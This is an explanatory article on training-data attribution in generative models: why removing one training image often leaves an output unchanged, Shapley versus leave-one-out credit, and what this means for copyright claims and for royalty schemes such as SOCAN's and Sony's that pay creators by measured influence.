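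### Does no effect mean no contribution?

In MIT's account, Dai argues that if removing a piece of training data doesn't change an output, that data didn't affect it. If the same is true of every other piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them.

The first step of this argument fails when training examples can substitute for one another. If 60 people vote for a proposal and 40 vote against it, removing any single vote would not change the result, but it would be odd to conclude that the 60 votes in favour did not contribute to it. Similarly, two identical training photographs can each have a leave-one-out effect of zero, although the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them.

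Dai and Gifford suspect that this kind of substitution causes attribution decay. They conjecture that large datasets repeat important features across many images, so other images make up for any one that is missing. If so, removing near-duplicates from the training data might make outputs easier to attribute. The same decay might appear in language models, since the redundancy is in the data rather than the type of model. They did not test either idea in their experiments.

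Interviewed in Yavuz's *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026), Dai concedes the point about groups, agreeing that the model wouldn't exist if every artist withdrew their work. He also agrees that a generator might still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* after losing the original, if traces of the painting remained elsewhere in the data. In Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, Paul Melcher, who has long worked in image licensing, makes this second point more forcefully, arguing that ablation removes one file while the work survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions.

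This objection also applies to the study's test of visual similarity. Dai and Gifford attribute a generated picture to the training image it most resembles, remove that image's unit and generate the picture again. If the new picture still most resembles the removed image, they count the attribution as false. They then divide the rate of these cases by the rate at which the closest match stays the same after an unrelated removal. For example, if it stays the same in 60% of cases when they remove the matched unit and in 80% when they remove another, the false attribution rate is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

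The rate rose with the size of the training set, which is good evidence that a close match is often unnecessary for producing the picture. But if a generator trained on two copies of a photograph reproduces it, it would probably still do so with one copy removed from the training data. The test would then count the attribution as false, even though the photograph was the source.

### What follows for copyright

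Showing that the copier had access to a work helps prove copying in a copyright case. Dai and Gifford suggest that a developer could use unattributability to dispute access, by showing that the generator would have made the same picture without the work. A developer could also generate pictures repeatedly and keep only those with a small radius. In MIT's account, Gifford says companies need to do this if they want to claim that their outputs aren't derived from particular people's work. Melcher replies that this presents a model with untraceable outputs as "a compliance achievement".

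Dai finds the implication ironic. He told Yavuz that if training on people's work is infringement, then "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." However, a training record can show that a developer used a painting even if removing it would not change a particular output. Yavuz also notes that a company could still be liable for how it trained the model.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, accepts more of the study's conclusion. In MIT's account, he says that reliable attribution would show whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence, but that the study gives reason to think attribution will fail for the models people care about. Courts would then need other ways to assess copying.

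### Paying for influence

Music companies are planning to pay people based on attribution. In July 2026, SOCAN, which collects royalties for more than 200,000 Canadian songwriters, composers and publishers, announced a partnership with the start-up Musical AI. According to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026), creators would choose whether to allow AI to use their work, and would be paid when their work measurably influences a generated track. In Pyo's *Korean startup targets 'legal AI music' via copyright tracking* (2026), the head of Neutune, a South Korean start-up, says that the technology to measure recordings' contributions is ready, but that consent and licensing remain unresolved.

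In February 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that Sony had developed a system that could calculate how much existing music contributed to an AI-generated song, such as 30% from the Beatles and 10% from Queen. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group develops tech to track original music in AI-generated songs (report)*, Sony connects to the underlying model to extract training data if the developer cooperates. Otherwise, the system compares the generated song with existing music.

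Sony could measure influence only with access to the model. It could then estimate how a generated song depends on the training data, for instance by unlearning, as Choi and colleagues did for text-to-music models. Extracting the training data alone would show what the model learned from, but not which recordings affected a particular song.

Comparing songs measures only resemblance. A recording that the model never trained on could get a high share because it sounds like one in the training data or belongs to the same genre. Sony AI's *Protecting Creators Rights in the Age of AI* similarly distinguishes attribution, which identifies the source of influence, from recognition, which maps relationships between works. *Nonparametric Data Attribution* (2025) reports that similarity methods for diffusion models often perform poorly because they ignore how the generator behaves.

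The public evidence for Sony's percentages is also limited. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026) traces the claim to a research paper and notes that other outlets largely repeated Nikkei's description of it. Three months later, Sony researchers wrote in *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* that current methods aren't reliable or robust enough for real-world use.

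Even with perfect measurements, the percentages would depend on the rule for dividing payment. Suppose a model could learn a chord progression from any one of ten songs. Removing one song would have no effect, so a rule that pays each song according to the effect of removing it alone would pay nobody. The Shapley value would give each song a tenth. If payment depends on a "measurable imprint", someone has to choose between these rules or find another one. People who contribute data can also manipulate attribution scores, and payment would give them a reason to do so.

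Melcher concludes in Kaptur that developers need reliable records before training, including lists of what they licensed and what they took without permission. A developer with such records could pay creators for the use of their work in training without tracing each output. Dividing the income from a particular song would still require a rule for sharing credit among recordings that could have replaced one another.
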